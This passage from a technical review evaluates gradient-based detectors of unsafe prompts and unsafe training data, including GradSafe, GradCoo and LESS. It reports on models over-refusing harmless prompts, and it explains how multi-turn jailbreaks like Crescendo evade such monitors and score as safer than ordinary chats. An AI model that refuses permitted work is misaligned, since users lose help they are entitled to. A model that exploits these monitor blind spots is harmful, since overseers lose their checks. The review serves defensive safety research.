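They also tested whether the shared directions affect training. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included wrongly refused prompts paired with helpful answers, and removed the ten directions from those prompts' gradients. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, the original model complied with 26 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66 per cent, and removing the directions raised it to 72 per cent, with almost no change in how often the model handled harmful prompts safely. The extra gain was modest, but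 it suggests that the directions are related to refusal. Separately, they used gradient dot products to predict how a training step on harmful prompts would change the model's preference for refusing harmless ones. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the actual change in this model.

If GradSafe's score reflected only whether the model would refuse a prompt, it would make the same mistakes as the model. Weak evidence suggests that it doesn't make all of them. In Chen, Hao and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 20 per cent of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Judging by its precision and recall, GradSafe flagged 32 of them, or 13 per cent. But Xie and colleagues wrapped each prompt in a request for help, which may have made refusals less likely, and a different threshold would have given a different figure.

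### Removing the signs

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*. They argue that the cosine itself suffers from "directional bias". Two prompts might strongly affect the same parameters but push them in opposite directions, and they think a detector should treat the gradients of such prompts as similar. For example, gradients of (2, −1) and (−2, 1) have a cosine of −1, even though they involve the same parameters in the same proportions.

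Their method, GradCoo, uses GradSafe's four reference prompts and the reply "Sure". It divides the gradient by model component, such as an attention head, rescales each part by its standard deviation, and replaces every entry with its absolute value. It then takes the dot product of the new prompt's gradient $g_p$ with the unsafe reference $g_u$ and with the safe reference $g_s$, and combines them:

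$$s = \frac{g_p\cdot g_u}{g_p\cdot g_u + g_p\cdot g_s}$$

The final score is the average of $s$ over all components. With the same model as GradSafe, this score raised the AUPRC from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat and from 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest.

GradCoo measures only which parameters a prompt's gradient involves and ignores the direction in which the gradient pushes them. It therefore treats the gradients (2, −1) and (−2, 1) as identical, even though a training step on one would undo a step on the other. Ignoring direction moves the score further from anything training does.

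In Yang and colleagues' ablations, removing the absolute values lowered the AUPRC on XSTest to 0.575. Keeping the signs can't be the only cause, because GradSafe also keeps them and scores 0.936 on the same prompts. The formula for $s$ is a more likely cause, because it works only if both dot products are positive. If they are 0.30 and 0.29, $s$ is 0.51. If they are 0.30 and −0.29, $s$ is 30, and if they are 0.30 and −0.31, it is −30. A few values this large could dominate the average over components.

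The AUPRC also fell to 0.571 without the rescaling, which is harder to explain. The length of the new prompt's gradient cancels out of $s$, so if the rescaling only divides by a constant, it can't change how any single component ranks the prompts, only how the components combine. With neither operation, the AUPRC was 0.585.

A fairer test of the objection would apply absolute values to GradSafe's cosines and change nothing else. GradCoo differs from GradSafe in three other ways: it compares prompts with a safe reference as well as an unsafe one, it uses whole components, and it doesn't select slices. Any of these might account for a gain of two to three points.

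GradCoo's success is also compatible with the refusal explanation. Prompts with the same reply have residuals with the same pattern of signs, so taking absolute values leaves the cosine between residuals unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried five other agreeable replies, from "Yes" to "Absolutely, I'm happy to help", and the AUPRC stayed between 0.940 and 0.960. We would expect this if the score depends on what the model would have said instead of the agreeable reply.

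### Is the gradient necessary?

If the score mostly reflects refusal, the model's output should be enough to detect unsafe prompts without computing a gradient. The decisive test would compare GradSafe with the probability that the model's first token begins a refusal, on the same prompts. Two published tests are similar to this one.

In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) measured refusal directly, though they did not test GradSafe. They took 200 prompts from ToxicChat, half of them toxic, had Llama-2 answer each one 100 times, and counted the refusals. The refusal rate detected toxic prompts with an AUPRC of 0.793, where chance is 0.5. The model's raw score for "I" as the first token did slightly better, at 0.838, and needed no sampling.

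On the full ToxicChat test set, they report the raw score for only one refusal word, "Cannot", which had an AUPRC of 0.540, well below GradSafe's 0.755. But "Cannot" is an unusual way to begin a refusal, and "I" did better in the small test. A logistic regression on the scores of all possible first tokens reached 0.913, compared with 0.816 for GradSafe-Adapt, which also trained on ToxicChat. With only ten training prompts, one of them toxic, the regression still reached 0.769. The results come from separate experiments that may have presented the prompts differently, but they suggest that the first token contains at least as much information as the gradient.

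Not all of that information concerns refusal. "Cannot" and "Unable" had some of the largest weights in the regression, and detection worked better with models that were harder to jailbreak. But the same method reached 0.635 with GPT-2, an early model with no safety training, so a trained detector can evidently also use a prompt's subject or style.

Another result counts against the simplest version of the refusal explanation. Hu, Piet and colleagues' regression used the logarithm of each token's odds. When they used plain probabilities instead, its AUPRC fell from 0.913 to 0.365. The useful differences must often lie in very small probabilities, such as between one in a thousand and one in a million. A residual contains plain probabilities, so such differences barely change it. GradSafe's 0.755 may therefore depend on the activations or on earlier layers, unless the regression on plain probabilities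 trained badly.

The second test compares the two kinds of detector directly, but it doesn't measure refusal. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the model's confidence, meaning the probability of its most likely first token, in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* They expected this probability to be lower for jailbreaks. The table gives the AUC of both methods for two models. AutoDAN generates natural-sounding jailbreaks automatically, and Cipher hides the request in a code. The first group of hand-written attacks sets the model's instructions against its safety training, and the second uses formats that safety training didn't cover.

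| Attack | GradSafe, Llama-2-7B | Confidence, Llama-2-7B | GradSafe, Vicuna-7B | Confidence, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| Hand-written, conflicting goals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Cipher | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Hand-written, unusual formats | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Confidence did better than GradSafe on three of the four attacks with Llama-2-7B but on only one with Vicuna-7B. Across all six models, GradSafe did better in 18 of 24 comparisons. With Vicuna, confidence had an AUC of 0.17 on AutoDAN, far below chance, because the model was usually more confident about AutoDAN's jailbreaks than about ordinary prompts. This shows why confidence is a poor substitute for refusal probability. A model can be just as confident, say 97 per cent, that it will begin with "Sure" and comply as that it will begin with "I" and refuse.

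Chen, Xia and colleagues' full method places a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before each prompt, which tends to raise the model's confidence more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks. It beat GradSafe in all 24 comparisons, sometimes by less than 0.01. The researchers tuned one setting on training data, an advantage GradSafe lacked. Even so, the result shows that a detector can match GradSafe on these attacks using only the model's output.

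To settle the question, researchers would need to calculate three scores for the same prompts: GradSafe's score, the probability of a refusal, and the probability of a refusal given that the model doesn't say "Sure". The third matters because the residual's direction depends on it. The most informative prompts would be harmless ones that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. OR-Bench-Hard has many of the first kind, since Llama-2-7B-Chat refuses about three-quarters of its prompts. Successful jailbreaks are examples of the second kind. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) gives an early hint about these, since it found successful multi-turn attacks hard to distinguish from ordinary conversations.

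If GradSafe gave higher scores to harmless prompts that the model refuses than to harmful prompts that it answers, its score would mainly measure refusal, and a developer could get much the same information without computing a gradient. If GradSafe scored the harmful prompts higher, even among prompts with equal refusal probabilities, the gradient would contain information about harm that is missing from the model's first token.

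## Do prompt detectors work on real conversations and other models?

GradSafe scores one prompt at a time, but an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages so that no single message looks dangerous. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues tested whether GradSafe still works against such attacks. They also tested it on real users' conversations, whose harmless messages vary far more than those in most test sets.

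### Synthetic and real conversations

Sheta and colleagues kept GradSafe's scoring rule and changed only the text it scores. For each user message, or turn, in a conversation, their method scores a window of consecutive user messages ending at that turn. The highest window score becomes the conversation's score. The method can score each message separately, using one-turn windows, or join all the user's messages and score them once. It doesn't use the model's answers, because the aim is to stop an attack before the model writes anything harmful.

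The attacks were 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks. The researchers compared them with 183 ordinary conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking and travel, and with 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, chosen to match the attacks in length. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

With three-turn windows, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations but 0.76 against the real ones. An AUC of 0.76 means a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation 76 per cent of the time.

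The threshold transferred even worse. The setting that worked best on the synthetic data flagged 8.7 per cent of the synthetic ordinary conversations but 90.9 per cent of the real ones. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while a threshold depends on their values, so when ordinary conversations score higher in general, a threshold can flag too many of them even if many attacks still score higher. A new threshold, set to flag 10 per cent of the real conversations, caught only 40 per cent of the attacks.

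Part of the gap may come from length, since the synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long. The method uses the highest score from any window in a conversation, so longer conversations have more chances to cross the threshold. If each window in an ordinary conversation had an independent 5 per cent chance of crossing it, the method would flag 10 per cent of two-turn conversations and 40 per cent of ten-turn ones. Sheta and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic set was easier in both length and subject matter, and their experiment can't separate the two effects.

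A manual check of the sample of real conversations found some jailbreak templates and role-play that tested the model's safety training. The researchers left these in because real traffic contains them. Some of the prompts counted as false alarms may therefore have been flagged correctly, but this could explain a rate of 90.9 per cent only if most of the sample consisted of attacks.

### Why more context made detection worse

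On Llama 3.1, the detector did not need the whole conversation to recognise an attack spread over several turns. The table gives the results against the real conversations, along with those of Llama Guard 3.

| Detector and text scored | AUC | Attacks caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, one-turn windows | 0.81 | 51% |
| GradSafe, two-turn windows | 0.79 | 42% |
| GradSafe, three-turn windows | 0.76 | 40% |
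| GradSafe, whole history | 0.74 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, three-turn windows | 0.45 | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3, whole history | 0.44 | 6% |

GradSafe did much better than chance in every setting. With one-turn windows, its AUC reached 0.90 for some kinds of attack, such as those that present a harmful request as a more acceptable one. It also did far better than Llama Guard, but Llama Guard is designed to read the model's answers as well as the user's messages. Here it received only the messages, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it normally performs.

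Sheta and colleagues attribute the advantage of short windows to dilution. Most turns in an attack are harmless by themselves, and adding them to the scored text adds gradient that doesn't point in the unsafe direction. A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the most harmful turn contributes a gradient of length 1 that has a cosine $c$ with the unsafe reference. Each of $n$ other turns adds a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to the reference and to all the other gradients. The cosine of the total is then

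$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+n}}$$

A cosine of 0.40 falls to 0.23 with two extra turns and to 0.15 with six. These are rough estimates, because an added turn also changes how the model processes the others, so the gradients don't simply add up.

Long conversations offer some support for this account, since dilution should hurt them most. In conversations with seven or more user turns, scoring one-turn windows gave an AUC of 0.86 and scoring the whole history gave 0.74, a wider gap than in the full set. Another possible explanation is that the score depends largely on how the model would respond if it did not say "Sure". Earlier messages can make a refusal less likely. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding unrelated turns to a fixed attack and measuring both its score and the probability of a refusal.

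If ordinary conversation merely adds an unwanted component to the gradient, removing that component should help. Sheta and colleagues tried three repairs, all with three-turn windows:

- They compared each score with a baseline from the surrounding context, by subtraction or division. The AUC fell from 0.76 to between 0.67 and 0.72.
- They estimated the directions typical of harmless conversations and removed them from the gradients. On 120 attacks and 120 ordinary conversations, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.70.
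- They built the unsafe reference from multi-turn attacks instead of single prompts. On 20 attacks and 20 ordinary conversations, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

Removing harmless directions gave the most informative result. It suggests that attacks and ordinary conversations differ partly in how far their gradients extend along the same directions, so removing those directions also removes evidence of an attack. Subtracting a common direction carries the same risk. The test of the new reference was too small to show much, because 20 conversations of each kind give 400 pairs to compare and the drop in AUC amounts to 12 of them.

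### Successful attacks can look safer than ordinary conversations

GradSafe did worse on an automated attack called Crescendo than on the human-written attacks. Crescendo begins with innocuous questions and gradually moves towards a harmful goal. Sheta and colleagues ran it against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals, and it succeeded 149 times. On these successful attacks, GradSafe's AUC was 0.50 with one-turn windows, which is chance. With three-turn windows it was 0.31, meaning that an ordinary conversation scored higher than a successful attack about 69 per cent of the time.

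The other 51 runs crashed for technical reasons and left only the original goal, stated openly in a single message. Including them raised the one-turn AUC from 0.50 to 0.59. Because AUC is an average over attacks, these figures imply an AUC of about 0.83 for the 51 open requests alone. GradSafe could therefore still distinguish openly harmful requests from the same real conversations.

The same calculation gives the open requests an AUC of about 0.93 when the method scores whole histories. A one-message request gets the same score in every setting, so the scores of ordinary conversations must have fallen when the method joined their messages. This fits the dilution explanation and shows that longer text lowers the scores of both harmless conversations and attacks.

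Dilution by harmless turns can't easily explain an AUC of 0.31 on its own, because it should make successful attacks look like ordinary conversations, with an AUC near 0.50. Sheta and colleagues point out that the attacks use neutral, formal language and that the harmful content appears mostly in the model's answers, while real users' messages can be emotional or touch on sensitive subjects. Length may also matter, since the successful attacks averaged about three turns, while 63 per cent of the real conversations had at least four and so had more chances to get a high score. But the AUC was still 0.32 when the whole history was scored at once, which gives every conversation only one chance.

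The results also fit the idea that GradSafe largely measures a model's tendency to refuse. A Crescendo run counts as a success only if the model gives a harmful answer, so selecting successful runs leaves only conversations in which the model did not refuse. If the idea is right, GradSafe should give these conversations low scores. Sheta and colleagues did not measure refusal probabilities, so their experiment can't confirm this.

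*SoK* (2025), a comparison of methods for blocking jailbreaks, provides stronger evidence from a test of single prompts. It tried 1,000 jailbreak prompts from a public collection on Llama-3-8B, and 7.8 per cent succeeded without a detector. GradSafe blocked 40 per cent of the prompts, but almost all of those would have failed anyway, so the success rate fell only to 7.7 per cent. If GradSafe had been equally likely to block successful and unsuccessful prompts, the rate would have fallen to about 4.7 per cent.

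Other internal safety scores have the same weakness. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied scores based mainly on a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. They put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, which produced harmful answers to 27. Their main score separated these 100 prompts from harmless ones in similar templates with an AUC of 0.80. But its AUC for separating the successful jailbreaks from the failed ones was 0.22, so the successful ones usually looked safer. With a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts, the score caught 42 per cent of the failed jailbreaks and 15 per cent of the successful ones.

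Prompts still contain some information about whether an attack will succeed. When Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on the same internal features to predict success instead of harmfulness, its AUC was 0.93. Unlike GradSafe, that classifier needed examples of successful and failed jailbreaks.

A detector that reads the model's answers avoids the problem, but it works only after the model has written something. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a monitor of this kind that caught 95.9 per cent of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless inputs. It caught only 81.5 per cent of all jailbreak attempts, because its designers did not intend it to catch failed ones. Their priorities were therefore the reverse of those behind the attention-based scores.

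### Results on other models

Sheta and colleagues repeated their main test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a new unsafe reference and newly selected parameters for that model. The AUC was between 0.55 and 0.59 in every setting. Whole histories did best and one-turn windows were among the worst, the opposite of what dilution would cause.

The change in order may not mean much, because there was little signal to dilute and the differences were small. Whole-history scoring caught 9.7 per cent of attacks at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, which is no better than flagging conversations at random. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the gradients related to safety are arranged differently in Qwen. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that Qwen refuses these attacks less often or in more varied words. They built only one reference for each model, so a different set of unsafe prompts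 might have worked better.

Thresholds did not transfer between models either. Xie and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25 for Llama-2, while the best one for Llama 3.1 on the synthetic data was about 0.02. When applied to Qwen, the Llama 3.1 threshold flagged between 39 and 83 per cent of real conversations, depending on the window.

Results from single-prompt tests on other models are more mixed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested GradSafe on four models with 12 kinds of jailbreak. They set thresholds to flag 5 per cent of the prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and counted false alarms on harmless prompts from real users. They then set new thresholds on real users' prompts and measured how many jailbreaks the detector caught. The table's last column gives the average AUCs for the same models from an earlier test in *Defending Jailbreak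 Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

| Model | False alarms with the Dolly threshold | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | AUC | AUC in the earlier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8% | 70% | 22% | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 65% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 35% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26% | 41% | 21% | 0.81 | 0.38 |

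The researchers set each threshold with only 200 prompts, so the false-alarm rate for Llama-2 could be due to chance, but the other three rates are too high for that. A simple classifier trained on the models' hidden activations had false-alarm rates of 12 to 20 per cent in the same test, so the problem isn't specific to gradients.

A high AUC also didn't guarantee good detection at a strict threshold. On Llama-2, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.96 against an attack that adds machine-generated text to the end of a request. It caught 81 per cent of these prompts when the threshold allowed 5 per cent false alarms, but none when it allowed 1 per cent.

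The two sets of AUCs disagree too much to give a reliable figure for any model. Both tests used largely the same collection of attacks, but the earlier one also counted harmless prompts that look dangerous among its ordinary prompts, which would lower the AUC. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For the attack with added text, GradSafe's AUC on Vicuna was 0.93 in Tehabsim and colleagues' test and 0.01 in the earlier one. A reversal this large suggests that the researchers implemented the method differently. The researchers who ran the earlier test were also comparing GradSafe with their own detector, so they had less reason to make it perform well.

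The choice of ordinary prompts may also help explain why Chen, Xia and colleagues got better results on six older models. They used curated collections of instructions and questions, which are probably easier to distinguish from jailbreaks than real users' messages are.

There is little evidence about newer models. In *SelfGrader* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that GradSafe needed about 50 gigabytes of extra memory on Llama-3-8B. It ran out of memory on Qwen2.5-7B and the more recent Qwen3.5-9B, so they have no GradSafe results for either. All the models with published results in these tests date from 2024 or earlier.

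### One attack per thousand conversations

Even the best result on real conversations, one-turn windows on Llama 3.1, would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 conversations, there are 100 attacks and 99,900 ordinary conversations. At 10 per cent false alarms, the detector catches 51 of the attacks and flags 9,990 ordinary conversations. The share of flags that are correct is

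$$\frac{51}{51 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.005$$

or about one in 200. If one conversation in 100 were an attack, about 5 per cent of the flags would be correct.

A stricter threshold is of limited help because it also catches fewer attacks. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test on Llama-2, GradSafe caught 22 per cent of jailbreaks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct. A detector that still caught 51 per cent of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000 ordinary conversations, for half its flags to be correct.

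These figures rule out blocking every flagged conversation, but a developer could send only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate check. At a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, this would cut the number of conversations needing that check by about 90 per cent, but 49 per cent of the human-written attacks would never reach it.

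## Can gradient similarity find unsafe training data?

A detector that wrongly flags one in ten ordinary conversations is of little use for blocking prompts, but someone cleaning a training set can tolerate many more false alarms. Removing 100 harmless examples from a set of 40,000 does almost no harm, so a ranking that puts most of the unsafe examples near the top may be good enough.

Researchers usually remove the training examples whose gradients are most similar to those of a few known unsafe examples, called targets, then retrain the model to see whether it gives fewer harmful answers. They disagree about how well this works, and much of the disagreement comes from how they choose the targets and what else is in the training set.

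### Planting unsafe examples

In the first version of their method, Pan and colleagues hid a few unsafe examples in 41,573 harmless chats from the UltraChat dataset. They added 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat in one experiment and 65 from XSTest-Response, which contains language models' answers to the XSTest prompts, in another. Each time, they also added more than 120 examples in which a possibly unsafe prompt receives a safe answer, such as a refusal. Developers often include such examples to make a model safer, so a good filter should leave them in.

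The score for a training example $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = \eta\,\cos\Big(\sum_{x \in T} g_x,\; g_z\Big)$$

where $T$ is the set of targets. The average learning rate $\eta$ is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The method adds up the targets' gradients before dividing by the length of the sum, so a target with a long gradient counts for more than one with a short gradient.

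About 0.2 per cent of the training examples in these experiments were unsafe, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.002. Even a score of 0.5 would be a large improvement.

### Neutral tokens in unsafe answers

Pan and colleagues found that a model's own harmful answers make poor targets when they are long, even though the aim is to find out where those answers came from. The unsafe tokens have larger gradients, but they are confined to a few passages, and most of the tokens are ordinary words that could appear anywhere.

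As a simplified example, suppose a target has 100 tokens, 10 of them unsafe. Each unsafe token contributes a gradient of length 3 along one direction, and each neutral token contributes one of length 1 along a perpendicular direction that all ordinary prose shares. The target's gradient is then (30, 90). A harmless answer of 100 neutral tokens has the gradient (0, 100), and a 100-token answer with 5 unsafe tokens has (15, 95).

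| | Cosine with harmless answer | Cosine with unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Neutral part removed from the target | 0 | 0.16 |
| Neutral part removed from the target and the training examples | No unsafe part left to match | 1 |

Without cleaning, the two answers score almost the same, and a little random variation could reverse their order. Cleaning only the target restores the order, but the unsafe answer still scores low because its neutral tokens dominate its gradient. Cleaning the answer's gradient as well gives it a high score.

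The first version of the method avoided the problem by choosing different targets. For jailbreaks, Llama Guard 3 screened the whole training set, and people then checked the flagged examples, which always numbered fewer than 200. The confirmed unsafe examples became the targets. For gender bias, where the model's answers are short, the researchers used those answers as the targets.

This version beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5 per cent in AUPRC on jailbreaks and 44.1 per cent on gender bias. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. But Pan and colleagues criticise moderation classifiers for covering only predefined kinds of harm, and their jailbreak method begins with one, Llama Guard. If Llama Guard misses a kind of harm completely, none of the targets will represent it.

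The 2026 version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral ones that make it fluent, and removes the noise the neutral tokens add to both the targets and the training examples. Its method, Denoised Representation Attribution, also works with hidden activations, so it no longer depends on gradients. It significantly improved existing attribution methods on jailbreaks and gender bias, and did better than leading detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers.

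However, removing neutral tokens may not help with refusals. A refusal to explain how to make a bomb contains many of the same critical words as an answer that explains it. A few ordinary words, such as "Here are the steps" or "I can't help with that", often distinguish the two. A method that removes those words as neutral could remove the evidence that an answer is safe.

### Why a model's own answers make poor targets

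*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, tests the choice of targets most directly. Two of its creators, Pan and Ma, also developed the method above. It compares two kinds of target for Pythia-1B, a small language model: prompts with unsafe answers from the same collections as the planted examples, and unsafe answers that the model wrote itself. The table gives the AUPRC of LESS, which compares gradients by cosine similarity after correcting for the Adam optimizer.

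| Planted examples | Answers from the collection | The model's own answers | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.010 |
| XSTest-Response | 0.724 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Changing the targets made a good detector no better than chance on two of the three collections. Neutral tokens are probably not the only reason, because answers from the collections also contain many of them.

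Part of the explanation may be mathematical. If a model with parameters $\theta$ samples an answer $r$ from its own probabilities $p_\theta$, the gradient of $\log p_\theta(r)$ is zero on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r)\big] = \sum_r \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(r) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The gradients of a model's own answers therefore average to zero, so they don't push its parameters in any consistent direction. If researchers keep only the unsafe answers, the average becomes the gradient of $\log P(\text{unsafe})$, where $P(\text{unsafe})$ is the probability that the model answers unsafely. This is the gradient a detector needs. But any single answer's gradient also contains a lot of random variation, which averaging over many sampled answers would reduce. And if the model almost always answers a prompt unsafely, $P(\text{unsafe})$ can hardly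 rise further, so the useful part of the gradient is small.

This account could also explain why the full gradient did no better than chance in Hinterleitner and colleagues' paraphrase experiment when the tested model had written its own answers.

A second possible explanation is style. Answers from the same collection tend to resemble one another, and a model trained mostly on UltraChat probably writes like UltraChat. The gradients of its harmful answers could then be closest to those of harmless chats.

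### Refusals that look like harmful answers

The perfect score on JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, also suggests that style matters. Jiao and colleagues attribute it partly to the examples' highly structured form. Their benchmark includes a harder setting that tests whether the scores depend on more than form.

In the easier, homogeneous setting, the training set has 10,000 UltraChat examples and 66 to 97 unsafe examples. The harder, heterogeneous setting adds 66 to 121 examples that resemble the unsafe ones but have safe answers, mostly refusals. The targets are 10 to 30 unsafe examples that are not in the training set. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the three collections, first without the added safe examples and then with them.

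| Score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.522 → 0.326 | 0.550 → 0.302 | 0.371 → 0.234 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.584 → 0.466 | 0.686 → 0.510 | 0.567 → 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.704 → 0.515 | 0.695 → 0.481 | 0.627 → 0.372 |
| DataInf | 0.563 → 0.328 | 0.552 → 0.304 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.571 → 0.313 | 0.609 → 0.334 | – |
| Cosine of hidden activations | 0.672 → 0.498 | 0.759 → 0.597 | 0.989 → 0.585 |

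Adding about a hundred safe examples to 10,000 made every score in the table much worse. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers, dropped only from 0.827 to 0.817, and Llama Guard 3 from 0.782 to 0.766. Attribution can still do better than a weak classifier such as OpenAI's moderation tool, which scored 0.269 before the addition and 0.253 after it.

On JailbreakBench, the drop is about what one would expect from scores that separate this collection from other data but don't separate its harmful examples from its safe ones. The collection has 70 unsafe examples and 100 safe ones that look similar. Ranking all 170 at the top in random order would give an AUPRC of about 70/170, or 0.41. With Pythia-1B, Grad-Dot and DataInf both scored 0.396, EK-FAC 0.373, Grad-Cos 0.434 and LESS 0.484. Without the safe examples, all five had scored at least 0.999. Those near-perfect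 results were therefore mostly due to the form of the examples.

The cosine did better on XSTest-Response. A method that put the collection's 66 unsafe and 121 safe examples at the top of its ranking, but in random order, would score about 0.35. Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC stayed close to 0.35 on the two smaller models, but Grad-Cos scored between 0.60 and 0.77 on all three models, and LESS between 0.62 and 0.74. So gradients can sometimes distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal. It is unclear why they do so on this collection and not on JailbreakBench.

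GradSafe's score on each collection was the same in both settings to three decimal places, with an average of 0.546. This is odd because GradSafe's scores depend on the prompt, and many of the added examples have dangerous prompts. Jiao and colleagues may not have recalculated the scores, so the unchanged results are weak evidence that GradSafe works well on refusals.

Grad-Cos, which normalizes the gradients, did better on average than Grad-Dot in every model and setting, while correcting for curvature added little. DataInf performed nearly the same as Grad-Dot in the harder setting, consistent with the close agreement between the two scores in Wei and colleagues' experiments. EK-FAC did somewhat better than Grad-Dot without the safe examples but lost most of that advantage when they were included. It also took 12 GPU-hours on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 2.5 for LESS. Neither EK-FAC nor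 DataInf could run on the 8-billion-parameter model in this setup.

Cosine similarity between hidden activations did better than LESS on both Llama models in both settings. In the easier setting on Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.989, well above WildGuard. An engineer who only wants to find examples that resemble known unsafe ones may therefore not need gradients.

### Two results that conflict

Pan and colleagues reported that their gradient method beat moderation classifiers even though their training sets contained refusals. *DATE-LM* found that in a similar setting WildGuard, a moderation classifier, beat every gradient score by a wide margin. The two papers tested closely related gradient methods, both using the cosine with Adam-corrected gradients, so the formula is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

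The choice of targets may explain why the two groups' results differ. Pan and colleagues took their targets from the training set, after a classifier and human annotators had checked them. There were only 97 or 65 unsafe examples to find, so the targets could have included a good share of them. An example's gradient has a high cosine with any sum that includes it, so the method would easily find the targets themselves if they remained in the ranking. Jiao and colleagues kept their targets out of the training set, which makes the task harder but gives a better idea of how the method would handle unsafe examples that nobody has seen yet.

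A fair comparison would give both approaches the same labels. If people inspect up to 200 examples to make the gradient method work, they could also use those labels to adjust a classifier or train a simple one on hidden activations.

### Removing thirty examples

Jiao and colleagues tested whether removing unsafe examples makes the model safer. In the easier setting, they removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model. GPT-4o graded the new model's answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got a 5, meaning it fully carried out the harmful request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three collections.

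| Training data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.7 | 46.0 | 62.2 |
| Without the top 30 by WildGuard | 45.1 | 44.2 | 57.3 |
| Without the top 30 by hidden activations | 38.0 | 42.2 | 61.1 |
| Without the top 30 by GradSafe | 38.7 | 41.3 | 60.2 |
| Without the top 30 by LESS | 35.1 | 37.1 | 50.0 |
| Harmless examples only | 33.3 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

LESS had the lowest success rate of the four filters in all nine combinations of model and collection. This is the benchmark's best evidence for using gradients, because WildGuard was better on average at identifying unsafe examples.

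The size of the benefit is harder to believe. Each training set contained at least 66 unsafe examples, so removing 30 left at least 36. Yet the models filtered with LESS were about as safe on average as models trained without any unsafe examples. On ToxicChat, the filtered Llama-3.1-8B was even safer than the version trained without unsafe examples, with a success rate of 22.7 per cent compared with 32.0.

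Random variation between training runs is probably large. With Pythia-1B on JailbreakBench, all four filters made the model less safe than no filtering, raising the success rate from 38.7 per cent to between 42.0 and 48.0 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, filtering by hidden activations raised it from 60.0 to 74.0 per cent. Removing up to 30 unsafe examples is unlikely to have caused such increases. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of answers from each model, which reduces variation from answer to answer but not between training runs.

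The tests also seem to have used few prompts. Every success rate for XSTest-Response is a multiple of 2 per cent, as it would be if the model answered ten prompts five times each. LESS also does worse on GPT-4o's average grades than on success rates. On average grades, it was the best filter in five of the nine cases, tied in one, and slightly or clearly behind another filter in the other three.

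WildGuard had an AUPRC of 0.930 on XSTest-Response, so most of the 30 examples it removed must have been unsafe. But removing them did not consistently lower the success rate, which rose from 74 to 80 per cent with Pythia-1B, fell from 68 to 66 with Llama-3.2-1B and stayed at 86 with Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining unsafe examples may have been enough for the models to learn the same behaviour, as with the planted zeros in Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, where each example made the others less necessary. Removing all the unsafe examples lowered the rates to between 52 and 62 per cent.

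To separate the effect of LESS from luck, researchers would need to retrain several times for each filter and also remove 30 random examples. They would need to vary the number removed, too. If LESS picks out the examples that matter most, its advantage should be largest when the filters remove few examples, and shrink once a good classifier has removed nearly all the unsafe ones.

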